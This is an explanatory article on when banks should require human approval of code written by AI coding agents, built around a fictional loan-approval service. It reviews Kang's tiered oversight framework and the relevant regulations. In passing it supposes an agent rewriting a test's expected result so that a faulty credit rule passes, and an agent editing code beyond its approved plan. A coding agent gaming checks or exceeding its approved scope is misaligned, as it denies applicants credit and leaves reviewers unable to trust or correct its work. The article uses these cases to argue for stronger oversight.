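# Human review of agent-written code in strategic functions: when to require it and how to classify the risk

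## Agent-written code and the question of who must approve it

Human review of agent-written code means that a person examines and approves software written by a coding agent before it goes into use. Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, test and sometimes deploy code over many steps with little human direction. Software firms have for decades asked one programmer to read another's work before accepting it, partly to catch mistakes and partly so that at least two people understand what the program does. But agents can write code faster than people can read it, and nobody can go back to the agent a year later for an explanation. Firms therefore have to decide whether a person must still approve all code and, if not, which code can go into use without approval.

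Who must approve agent-written code depends largely on what the code does. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, uses the example of a fictional commercial bank with three software systems: a loan-approval service, a mobile app that customers use to check balances and move money, and a build pipeline that assembles and tests the bank's programs and that customers never see. A fault in the loan service can deny credit to people who qualified for it, while a fault in the build pipeline usually delays the bank's engineers by an afternoon.

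### One change, from request to production

Suppose the bank decides to lower the minimum credit score for small personal loans from 640 to 620. A product manager writes the request, and an engineer gives it to a coding agent. A few years ago the engineer would have written the code herself, perhaps with an assistant that completed her lines. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) distinguishes such assistants from agents that search a repository (a project's store of code), edit several files, run tests, fix failures and repeat the process. The bank's agent finds each place where the loan service uses the old score, changes it, writes tests for the new rule and runs them until they pass.

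The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the main copy of the code. Engineers call the proposed edits a change, and they review and deploy it as a unit. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the change. Typical steps include running tests, checking whether the new code affects existing features and scanning for security vulnerabilities (Kumari, 2026, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*).

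Such checks can miss errors that come from misreading the request. For example, the request may call for a score of 620 or more, but the agent writes a rule that requires a score above 620. If the agent misread the request, its own tests probably contain the same mistake, so they pass. Nothing crashes, and the bank refuses every applicant who scores exactly 620. Kang would have separate agents write and test the code, which helps, but both can still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

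The reviewer then reads the diff, a listing of the lines added and removed, and approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. The bank decides whether this step is required. The main copy of the code usually sits on a protected branch, which can block a merge until a colleague has reviewed the change or until a required automatic check has passed, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains. If the bank requires only the automatic check, the 620 fault is merged without human review.

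After the merge, the pipeline builds the new version and deploys it to production, the live system that handles real applications. Some firms deploy as soon as a change merges. Others ask a person to authorise the release separately, so a person may approve a change at the merge, at the release, at both or at neither. Engineers then monitor the live service's error rates, response times and perhaps the proportion of applications it approves. If something looks wrong, they can roll back to the earlier version. In this case, a rollback removes the faulty rule but also restores the old minimum of 640, so the bank keeps refusing applicants at 620 until somebody corrects the new version. Rolling back also doesn't reverse the refusals the bank has already made.

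A reviewer may also be the only person who can answer for the code afterwards. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software releases, observe that the usual controls assume the author of a change will stay available to answer questions about it. An agent does not stay available after its session ends. They propose keeping a signed record of each session, which is close to what their employer sells, but their observation does not depend on that proposal. When the bank's auditors ask why the loan rule works as it does, the reviewer may be the only person who has ever formed a view of it.

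### How much code agents write

Companies that sell AI report the highest shares of AI-generated code. Pichai (2026) said in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of new code at Google in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The Russian technology firm Yandex claimed a 90% share of new lines of code for November 2026, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026).

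These firms all report their own figures, and they count different things. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to its model Claude. It leaves out scripts and experiments, which bring its executives' estimates to 90% or more. Google counts all AI-generated code, presumably including lines that an engineer accepted from a completion tool, so the share that agents wrote by themselves is probably smaller.

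GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, has data from many organisations. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports from the company's annual figures that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The true share may be higher because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. However, a pull request can be one line or ten thousand, and activity on GitHub is not much like a bank's. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), which summarises the same figures, reports that about 55% of all commits (saved sets of edits) since June were in new repositories. A bank's loan service is likely to be old code that many other systems depend on.

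The best outside estimate is lower than these numbers. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University analysed work records from more than 700 firms that develop software. According to UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*, agents accounted for 10.8% of all pull requests in their sample as of March 2026, even though 95% of the firms had adopted coding agents. GitHub's figure for the same month was 17%. Both figures predate the steepest part of the rise, so neither is much help in estimating the current share at an established firm.

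Agents' changes also tend to get accepted. @IT reports that in September, 90% of GitHub pull requests with detected agent involvement merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. In February, the rate for agрents' pull requests was slightly lower than for the others. These rates don't measure human approval, because a project's owners can let changes merge on automatic checks alone.

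None of these figures covers banks separately. Reporting on banks deals mostly with who may use the tools. *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has restricted Anthropic's and GitHub's coding products largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, while BNY allows wider access. The approval problem arises once code is produced faster than people can read it, whatever the exact share written by agents. Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck in its own engineering.

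### In the loop, on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself and a person monitors it and can intervene. The difference matters when the person does nothing, perhaps because she is ill or has two hundred other changes to review. In that case, a new loan rule waits if she is in the loop but goes live if she is on it.

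A *strategic function* is an activity that a regulator or a firm singles out for human involvement. The term has little to do with corporate strategy. Kang takes it from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk, which he reports requires human participation or oversight whenever a financial institution uses AI for such functions. The policy's list includes approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers. The fictional bank's loan-approval service approves credit, so it counts as a strategic function.

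*Internal tooling* is software that only a firm's own staff use, such as build pipelines, test environments and logging. The bank's mobile app does not fit well into a scheme whose only categories are strategic functions and internal tooling. Customers depend on the app every day, yet most of its code, such as the layout of a statement or the wording of a menu, makes no approval decisions.

### The GAIE proposal

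Kang, who works at the cloud-services company DoiT International, published his paper in June 2026. It proposes Governed AI-Assisted Engineering (GAIE), a framework that matches the amount of human oversight to the risk of each coding task.

GAIE covers the development pipeline: how agents write code and how that code reaches production. It does not cover the behaviour of AI models that the bank already uses with customers. For example, GAIE applies when an agent edits the minimum score in the loan service, but if the service also contains a machine-learning model that scores applicants, the bank must validate that model under separate model-risk rules. Kang adds his tiers to the bank's cybersecurity review and ordinary development controls, which remain in place.

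A fixed decision procedure sorts tasks into the tiers by regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data involved. Kang's own examples for the bank show the result:

| Tier | Kang's name for it | Example task | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-in-the-loop | Lower the loan threshold | Approves the agent's approach before it writes code, then authorises deployment |
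| 2 | Human-over-the-loop | Add a date filter to the mobile app | Approves deployment |
| 3 | Automated with monitoring | Add retry logic to the build pipeline | Nothing beforehand; steps in if monitoring turns up a problem |

In Tier 2 the agent writes and tests alone, but nothing goes live until a person agrees. By the ordinary definition that person is in the loop, although the tier's name is easy to confuse with a human on the loop. In Tier 1 the agent must also stop and hand back control before it writes anything, and the reviewer records her decision, her reasons and any changes she made. Only in Tier 3 can code reach production without anyone's approval. Whether a human must approve the code therefore depends on the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3, while the boundary around strategic functions determines how early and how thoroughly a person gets involved. In every tier, the agent that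 wrote the code may not approve its deployment.

Kang proposes tiers because he rejects two simpler policies, reviewing every agent-written change and reviewing none. He argues that people read code no faster than before, so waiting for an ordinary review of every change would use up the time the agent saved. He cites Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, where researchers who deployed agents with humans in the loop found the cost of human feedback high. With no review, code that governs credit approval would reach production without any evidence that a human oversaw it, which he regards as a direct violation of what supervisors expect. He compares the problem to driving automation, where an industry standard defines six levels that each require a different degree of human attention.

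The objection to reviewing everything concerns cost, so it weakens if review becomes cheaper or if a firm's agents make few changes. It also gives no reason to skip review of the loan service, which is a small part of the bank's engineering work. The objection to reviewing nothing concerns proof of compliance, so it would hold even if reviewers never caught a fault. But it applies only where a supervisor requires human involvement in the code as well as in the lending decisions the code makes. Kang interprets the Bank of Thailand's policy as requiring both, but says no regulator has validated his interpretation.

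GAIE is one author's proposal, with no deployment data. The bank is invented, and the productivity estimate is calculated from assumed figures. A planned consultation with five to eight practitioners had not happened when the paper was published. Kang lists most of these limits himself. The paper doesn't show that adopting the framework would make a bank safer, but the framework is worth close attention because its case for tiers is precise enough for others to test.

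### The two questions

A firm has to decide whether to require human approval for agent-written code that serves a strategic function, and how to identify that code. It could consider the code's function, its effect on customers, whether anyone can undo its effects, or how much other software depends on it. The two questions are hard to answer separately. A strict approval rule is practical only if it covers a modest amount of code, but a firm that defines the category too narrowly may leave out a shared component that the loan service relies on, such as a routine that rounds interest rates.

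Three main answers are on offer:

- Review every change, whoever or whatever wrote it; Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-generated code describes something like this policy.
- Review by risk tier, as Kang proposes and as Nadia Rinsky of the toolmaker JetBrains suggests more loosely in Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work* (2026), where she contrasts early prototypes with critical services that could need a person to review every change closely.
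- Rely on automated checks and call in a person only when they flag something, a position that Kainan and Hershman approach with their plan to test each agent's session record against written policies.

Much of the disagreement is about what a human approver adds to good automated checks. If she mainly catches faults, the number she catches should determine where her approval is required. But a bank may want her to approve a loan rule even if she catches very few faults, so that someone is accountable for it.

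## Reviewing the code and reviewing the decisions it makes

The value of human approval also depends on what the person approves. In the loan-approval service, a person can approve the agent's plan, the finished code, its deployment, or each credit decision that the code later produces. All four are called human oversight, so a bank and its regulator can agree that a human must be involved and still have different people in mind.

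### Four things a person can approve

The 620 fault from the earlier example, where the agent's rule refuses applicants who score exactly 620, looks different at each point:

| What she approves | What she has in front of her | How often | Would she catch the 620 fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | A description of the rules and files it intends to change | Once per task | Only if the plan spells out what happens at exactly 620 |
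| The finished code | The lines added and removed | Once per change | Yes, if she checks the comparison against the request |
| The deployment | Test results, security scans, the rollback plan | Once per release | Probably not, because the tests pass |
| A credit decision | One applicant's details and the service's recommendation | Once per application | Yes, if she sees refusals and knows the new minimum |

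The bank can approve the plan, review the code or authorise deployment without doing the other two. An engineer might approve a plan to lower the minimum score wherever the service checks eligibility, and never look at the resulting code. Ordinary pull-request review skips the plan because the reviewer first sees the change after the agent has finished it. A release manager can authorise deployment without reading the code, because her job is to check that the tests passed, that no other release conflicts with this one and that engineers can roll it back.

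A loan officer can approve every loan the service recommends without reading its code. If she sees only the recommended approvals, she won't see applicants with a score of 620, because the service has already refused them. If she also sees refusals, she might notice one that contradicts the new policy and uncover the fault within a day. The bank could also do the reverse and have an engineer review the rule carefully, then let the service grant and refuse loans without anyone checking its decisions.

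Code review and decision review also catch different faults. If the service handles 2,000 applications a day, one approval of the code covers 2,000 decisions by the next evening, and a mistake in the code recurs for every applicant it affects. A loan officer is better placed to notice a problem specific to one applicant, such as a credit file that mixes up two people with the same name. Code review would not help that applicant, because even correct code would refuse him on the basis of that file.

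No tier of Kang's framework makes reading the finished code line by line a separate step. Even in Tier 1, where a person approves both the approach and the deployment, the second review is of collected evidence, which includes test results, security scans and a trace of how the agent generated the code. A careful reviewer would surely read the code anyway, but a bank could follow every step of the framework and still release the 620 fault with two human approvals on record.

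"In the loop" and "on the loop" are therefore incomplete descriptions until they specify what the human is reviewing. The most recent official definitions come from the framework that accompanies *Super Intelligence* (2026), published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI. According to *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the OCC gives "in the loop" and "on the loop" roughly their ordinary meanings, but a human on the loop must actively monitor the system and have the authority and practical ability to intervene.

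An engineer who approves the pull request is in the loop for the agent's output, which is code. If the bank then lets the service decide loans while a manager watches the approval rate, the manager is on the loop for credit decisions, provided he can stop the service. A manager who only gets a weekly report would not be on the loop.

### The regulatory argument

Regulators wrote most of their rules on human involvement with credit decisions in mind. Kang extends them to code, and his argument has three steps:

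1. Regulators require human involvement when a bank uses AI for a strategic function.
2. A bank that has an agent write its credit-approval code is using AI for a strategic function.
3. Therefore a human must review that code.

Kang relies on these steps, though he doesn't number them, when he claims that the oversight question "transfers" from a model's outputs to the development pipeline once agents write code for regulated functions. His conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that reviewing the code is the kind of human involvement the regulator wants. A bank where a loan officer approves each loan already has a human involved in credit approval, so it could argue that it has done what the regulator asked, however its software was written.

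### What the Bank of Thailand asks for

The Bank of Thailand policy that Kang relies on for the first step is a circular of September 2025, numbered ThoPho 3.5994/2568. Kang calls its requirement explicit. However, *Bank of Thailand AI Risk Management Guidelines*, by the security vendor Thales, cites the same number and calls the document a policy guideline, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls it voluntary. These accounts may be compatible, since a supervisor can publish a guideline that lacks the force of a statute and still ask about it at the next inspection. But such a guideline is weaker support than Kang suggests when he calls leaving such code unreviewed a "direct violation".

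The guidelines also appear to scale human involvement to the risk. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025), a law firm's summary, providers must embed human oversight in their decision-making processes to a degree that matches the risk and impact, especially when they use AI in strategic functions or customer interactions, such as loan approval and account opening. The law firm's summary of the June draft, *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines For Financial Service Providers* (2025), includes the oversight requirement but doesn't mention its degree. Both summaries are English paraphrases, so the difference may partly reflect how they were written. Scaling fits Kang's tiers, but it means that a bank can't use the list of strategic functions to determine a fixed form of approval.

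Both versions place the oversight in decision-making. Under the September guidelines, firms should also tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them contact a member of staff. These provisions concern people taking part in lending, and neither summary mentions writing lending software.

Kang compared his framework with the circular and reports that the framework addresses nine of ten applicable control domains. Elsewhere in the paper, he reports that it addresses all 17 applicable requirements, out of 18 in total. Neither count is evidence that the circular covers agent-written code, because Kang assumed that it does when he matched its requirements to parts of his framework.

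### Whether writing credit code is using AI for credit

The Bank of Thailand's June draft poses the most serious difficulty for Kang's argument. It defined AI as systems that mimic human intelligence, including generative and agentic AI, and excluded rule-based automation. Tilleke & Gibbins give two examples of excluded automation, robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed clerical steps) and condition matching.

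The fictional bank's minimum score is condition matching, because the service refuses any applicant who scores below 620. The draft definition excludes condition matching, so the loan rule doesn't count as AI. The coding agent does, but it writes software rather than approving credit. On a plain reading, then, the bank isn't using AI to approve credit, and an agent-written credit rule may fall outside the policy. This depends on whether the Bank of Thailand kept the exclusion, which the law firm's summary of the final guidelines doesn't mention.

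The answer changes if the loan service also contains a machine-learning model that scores applicants, because the service is then itself an AI system that the bank uses for credit approval. The final guidelines call for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with testing before and after deployment. That would naturally include changes to the code around the model, whether an agent or a human engineer wrote them.

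Kang's reading looks better for a different kind of task. Suppose the bank gives the agent ten years of loan records and asks it to write rules that separate good borrowers from bad ones, and the agent writes 400 if-statements. Each one is condition matching, but together they function like a trained scoring model, and no person chose any of them. If their form alone exempted them, a bank could avoid oversight of its AI by having it write its conclusions as code.

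A product manager chose the 620 threshold, and the agent only had to put it in the code. The agent misread her, and that affected who got credit, but an engineer who made the same mistake would have affected the same applicants. Kang himself argues that the bank is responsible for its code whether a human or an agent wrote it. That principle supports equal controls for both, including the same review of credit rules.

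His treatment of the circular is also a little uneven. He leaves out its customer-disclosure requirement because he says it doesn't apply to development tools, but he applies its human-participation requirement to those same tools. He could reply that disclosure protects people who interact with an AI, and customers don't interact with a coding agent, while the participation requirement depends on the function the AI is used for. That's a fair reply, but it assumes a broad reading of what it means to use AI for a function, which is what he needs to establish.

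The phrase "using AI for a strategic function" therefore fits the 400 derived rules well but the 620 threshold poorly. A bank applying the Thai guidelines could ask whether a person or the agent chose the content of the credit rule and, if the agent chose it, treat the rule as it would treat a model.

The OCC's framework bases risk more on the consequences of failure, how much agency the system is given and how closely people oversee it than on technical sophistication. A bank therefore could not dismiss the loan rule as low-risk just because it is simple. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. It also lists some coding assistance as an example of high-risk use.

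But the OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it either, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The federal banking agencies' revised guidance on model risk, from April 2026, creates no requirement here because it excludes generative and agentic AI.

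Examiners can still raise concerns. However, according to Crowell & Moring, since 2 November 2026 the OCC has had to find an actual violation of law, or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, before issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix something. The absence of a human code reviewer would rarely meet that standard by itself.

### Credit decisions under European law

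The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

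These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from that month, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

Article 14 concerns the system in use and its outputs. An engineer who approves a pull request isn't overseeing the system in use, so the Act gives Kang's argument little direct support, although he maps his Tier 1 to this article. The Act also doesn't cover simple software. To count as AI, a system must infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and a recital on the definition excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

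The recital classifies rules by their origin, while the Thai draft classified them by their form. A person defined the 620 threshold, so it falls outside the Act. An agent derived the 400 rules from loan records, so the recital doesn't exclude them. A bank could argue, though, that fixed if-statements don't infer anything once they are running. The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

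Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right doesn't depend on any definition of AI, so it covers a decision made by a single hard-coded threshold as well as one made by a neural network. A bank may automate the decision if a contract with the applicant makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant contest the decision and have a human intervene.

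Approving the code cannot satisfy this right, because the engineer who read the threshold rule in March knew nothing about the woman it refuses in June. European data protection authorities stated in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A loan officer can provide that without seeing any code. If she overturns every contested refusal at 620, the bank may well have complied with Article 22, but the error remains in the code and applicants who never complain are still refused.

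### Rules for software changes, whoever writes them

The stronger legal case for reviewing the loan rule comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is not specific to AI and has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their information systems in a controlled way. The European Commission's detailed rules under DORA require the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. In the loan example, neither the product manager who asked for 620 nor the team whose agent wrote the rule can approve the change.

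DORA makes Kang's broad reading unnecessary. The loan rule needs independent approval because it is a change to a bank's software, regardless of whether the rule is AI or what the agent was "used for". The requirement would also apply if a tired engineer had written the same fault.

It is less certain whether the approver must be a human who reads the code. The detailed rules refer to independent functions and do not expressly require a person to read each change. They require source code reviews, but describe these as including static and dynamic testing, much of which tools can perform. A bank could argue that an automatic check counts as an independent function if a separate team designs and controls it. That argument might succeed for a change to the build pipeline, but relying on it for credit code would be risky because the drafters presumably expected people to approve changes.

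Kang's rule that an agent may not approve its own deployment provides some independence, but it would provide little if one team ran both agents on the same instructions. DORA applies to both the build pipeline and the loan service. It tells firms to base change management on risk, but otherwise gives little help in deciding which changes deserve closer review.

On 21 May 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) sent the firms it regulates a letter about cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models. In it, DFS recommends that firms consider extra testing and validation, "including human oversight, for AI-generated code prior to deployment in production environments", as quoted in the law firm Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). This places a person between the agent and the live system, as Kang wants,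 and it isn't limited to strategic functions.

However, the letter is advice. It uses the words "may include", and Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector* (2026) reports that DFS emphasised that it imposes no new requirements. But New York's binding cybersecurity regulation requires written procedures for developing in-house software securely, so an examiner could reasonably ask why a bank thought human review unnecessary.

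The letter's purpose also limits its use for credit code. DFS was worried that new models can find and exploit vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale, so a reviewer who follows its advice will look for openings that an attacker could use. The 620 fault gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so a bank could put every agent-written change through a human security review and still turn those applicants away.

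### Whether a named person should answer for the code

Outside the EU, then, a bank can largely decide for itself whether a person must approve its agent-written credit code. The usual reason to require approval anyway is accountability, since a bank is responsible for its lending software whoever wrote it. The Bank of Thailand holds boards and senior management accountable for operations involving AI, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, and using AI does not change an American bank's existing legal obligations. An agent can't be held accountable or answer a regulator's questions, so a person who can should sign off on each change by name. Having to sign will presumably make that person read the change more carefully, and it gives auditors and refused applicants someone to ask about it.

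The bank's responsibility is hard to dispute, but it doesn't directly follow that an engineer must sign for each change. In Britain, the Senior Managers Regime makes a named executive responsible for each major area of a bank, though she doesn't read pull requests. Regulators can act against her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. The OCC discloses in a footnote to its framework that AI helped prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency doesn't name the human, but it is just as answerable for the text. A signature on each change is worth having if it makes the person who signs review the code more carefully and that person has the power to refuse.

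Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

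One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on operator error. The operators had misleading instruments. A control room light showed whether a relief valve had been sent the command to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open.

The loan reviewer could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has two hundred changes to review by Friday, hasn't seen the product manager's original request and needs her director's permission to delay a release. She approves the 620 change in ninety seconds. When the fault is discovered six weeks later, the log contains her name, the time and her signature, and the bank can tell its regulator that a human approved the code. Kang would keep these records for accountability, but here they make her the obvious person to blame and don't mention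 the director who set her workload.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the AI Act. It criticises the Act's underlying assumption that oversight makes AI regulation effective. It finds no evidence offered for this assumption and no clear definition of what oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to work out what would count as meaningful oversight. It also cites Koulu's 2020 warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

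To prevent this, the OCC says a designated reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. For the 620 change, the reviewer would have to know the bank's lending policy, see the original request next to the code, be able to block the release without asking anyone, and have few enough other changes to read this one properly. If a bank relies on human review when it assesses the risk of an AI system, Crowell & Moring advise it to make sure that the human's part isn't reduced to "a nominal click".

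An approved plan would give her some extra control. The OCC warns that activity outside an AI system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Similarly, if a coding agent's approved plan covers only the eligibility check and the agent also edits the interest calculation, the reviewer can reject the change for exceeding the plan, without having to show that the extra edit does harm.

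Kang calls this danger governance fatigue. He would track how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the agent's work, so a person who spends ninety seconds on every credit rule would stand out. He also argues that reviewers who focus on a few important changes are less likely to approve them without proper review. That is plausible, but his measures are indirect, because a reviewer who modifies almost nothing may be approving changes without checking them or may be reviewing code that needs few changes.

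Elish's objection is strongest when a bank adds an approver and changes nothing else. If a bank can give its reviewers enough time and information, and the power to refuse, it has good reason to make one of them sign for each credit rule. If it can't, it would do better to record which executive decided how many changes each reviewer must handle.

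## Where internal tooling ends and a strategic function begins

A bank that wants a named reviewer to sign for each credit rule must first decide which changes affect one. The simplest way is to classify software by function. The bank lists its strategic functions, records which software carries out each one, and requires a person to approve any change to that software. Changes to internal tooling can go live on automated checks alone. This test classifies most of the fictional bank's code sensibly, but it misses some ordinary changes to internal tools that can alter who gets a loan.

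### The case for a list of functions

A list is quick to use and hard to argue with. An engineer looks up the loan service, finds it on the list and knows that her change needs approval. She doesn't have to estimate how likely a fault is or how much harm it would do, so she can't persuade herself that this change is low-risk. An auditor can later check that every change to the listed software has an approval.

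Kang checks function first, so a change to a strategic function goes to Tier 1 however it rates on customer proximity, reversibility or data sensitivity. He adds that clear boundaries around these functions let firms calibrate oversight precisely. A regulator's list also limits the bank's discretion, because the bank can't quietly drop credit approval from it the way it could adjust its own risk scoring until the results suited it.

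However, regulators list activities rather than files, so somebody at the bank has to keep a registry of which files implement credit approval. That registry goes out of date as engineers move code around. Kang lists a stale registry as a threat to his framework and proposes a quarterly review. When agents merge changes every day, new credit code could stay off the registry for most of three months.

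### Changes the list sorts wrongly

Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, a note to programmers that the computer normally ignores. The comment is in the loan service, so a person must approve the plan and then the deployment. In Kang's illustrative timings, a Tier 1 task takes about four hours and a Tier 3 task about eight minutes. The bank could avoid most of this delay by building the service with and without the edit. If the two programs are identical, the edit can't affect an applicant.

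That mistake wastes a few hours, but the opposite mistake can lead the bank to wrongly refuse people loans. For example, the bank's loan service uses a date library, which is code that several programs share, to check that an applicant's last missed payment was at least 24 months ago. An agent tidies up how the library handles the ends of months, and for some dates it now counts one month too few. The loan service starts refusing people who qualify, although nobody has changed the service's own code.

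A data feed can do the same. Every night a job copies credit scores from an outside bureau into the bank's database. When a score is missing, the job leaves a blank, and the loan service passes the application to a loan officer. An agent changes the job to store a zero instead. Zero is below the 620 minimum, so the service rejects the application.

Kang's examples of Tier 3 work include adding a field to internal logging. Such a field could record what type of phone each applicant used, which is harmless on the day it goes live. A year later, an analyst might train a new credit model on the logs, and the model might give some weight to phone type. From then on, changing how the bank records phone types could change people's credit scores. Kang would raise the tier when a new strategic dependency appears, but somebody has to notice that the analyst has created one.

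The build pipeline is harder to place because it never handles a loan application. Kang requires no human approval for its new retry logic, but he doesn't specify what the pipeline retries. His rating seems right if it retries failed downloads, but rerunning failed tests would weaken a control on credit code. With three attempts, a loan-service test that fails half the time has a seven in eight chance of passing at least once, so an intermittent fault will usually get through.

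Changes to the tests raise the same concern. A test that submits an applicant with a score of exactly 620 and expects an approval would catch the 620 fault. But an agent told to get the build passing could change the expected result to a refusal, and the faulty rule would then pass.

Even tests that nobody has weakened cover only the cases someone thought to write. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) describes code that catches every internal error and returns "deny", so the calling program can't tell a malfunction from a genuine refusal. A loan service written that way would refuse every applicant during a database outage and still pass its tests for correct refusals. Kwon examined five files and didn't run their projects' automated checks himself, so his example illustrates the fault but doesn't establish how common it is.

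### Tracing what depends on what

Dependency analysis catches some of the changes that a list misses. It replaces the question "is this file on the list?" with "does anything on the list use this file?" and works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers mark the components that carry out strategic functions, such as the part of the loan service that checks eligibility.
2. A tool scans the source code and records which components call which others. The result is a map with an arrow from each caller to the component it calls.
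3. When an agent changes a component, the tool follows the arrows backwards, to the component's callers, then to their callers, and so on.
4. If this reaches a marked component, the bank raises the tier of the change, as Kang proposes.
5. The tool redraws the map whenever the code changes, because any edit can add a new call.

The tool traces back one step from the date library and finds the eligibility check. A human therefore reviews the edit to month-end handling, and at least has a reason to ask what the library does for loans.

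The same procedure can flag far too many changes. Most programs rely on a handful of shared libraries, so an edit to a text-formatting routine may lead back to the loan service, the mobile app and much of the bank's other software. A more detailed map can spare the bank from reviewing many harmless changes by showing which routines in a library the loan service uses. But it is harder to draw and will miss some real links, because programs choose some of their calls only while running.

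Here is how the examples come out:

| Change | On the function list? | Does the call map link it to credit approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected comment in the loan service | Yes | Yes, though it can do no harm |
| Month counting in the date library | No | Yes |
| Missing scores in the nightly feed | No | No, because the two programs share only a database |
| New logging field | No | It won't show the later use in training the model |
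| Retry logic in the build pipeline | No | No, because the loan service never calls the pipeline |
| Expected answer in a loan-service test | Only if the bank lists tests too | No, because the test calls the service and the service never calls the test |

### What a call map leaves out

The feed writes to a database table that the loan service reads, but the two never call each other. A bank can add such links by recording which programs write and read each table. That would catch the feed, and it would catch the logging field too, provided the analyst trains the model with a program the bank knows about. If she downloads the logs to a spreadsheet, the bank's records won't show how she uses them after that.

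Configuration is another gap, because a bank may store the minimum score in a settings file, where lowering it from 640 to 620 changes no program code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents use code, includes tests and configuration files in its definition of code, and a bank's registry should do the same. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, already advises developers who lack an approved process for configuration data to establish one.

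An internal tool can also affect a strategic function through the people who use it. Suppose a bank manager watches a dashboard of daily loan approvals and has the power to stop the service. An agent changes the dashboard to show a 30-day average, which makes the line smoother. When a fault later cuts approvals by a fifth, the line barely moves for several days, and the manager lets the service run. No program depends on the dashboard, so a map of software dependencies won't show the connection. The bank has to ask its staff which tools they rely on when they make or supervise credit decisions.

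Kang's fail-safe rule, which moves a change up to Tier 1 when confidence in its classification is low, gives limited protection against a missing link in the map, because a missing link doesn't lower anyone's confidence. If the map shows no path to a strategic function and no other rule applies, the change falls into Tier 3 by default. Kang acknowledges that confidence in wrong information can defeat his classification.

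### How makers of cars and aircraft rate their tools

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have long dealt with internal tools that can damage a critical product. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, isn't installed in the car, but a fault in it can cause a fault in the braking software. Safety standards therefore rate a tool by how it could affect the product.

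ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns each tool a confidence level from 1 to 3. The level depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, and if so, how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or detect the malfunction. A tool at level 1 needs no further checking. At levels 2 and 3, the engineers must qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it can be trusted for that use, for example by validating it or showing that its makers followed a structured development process.

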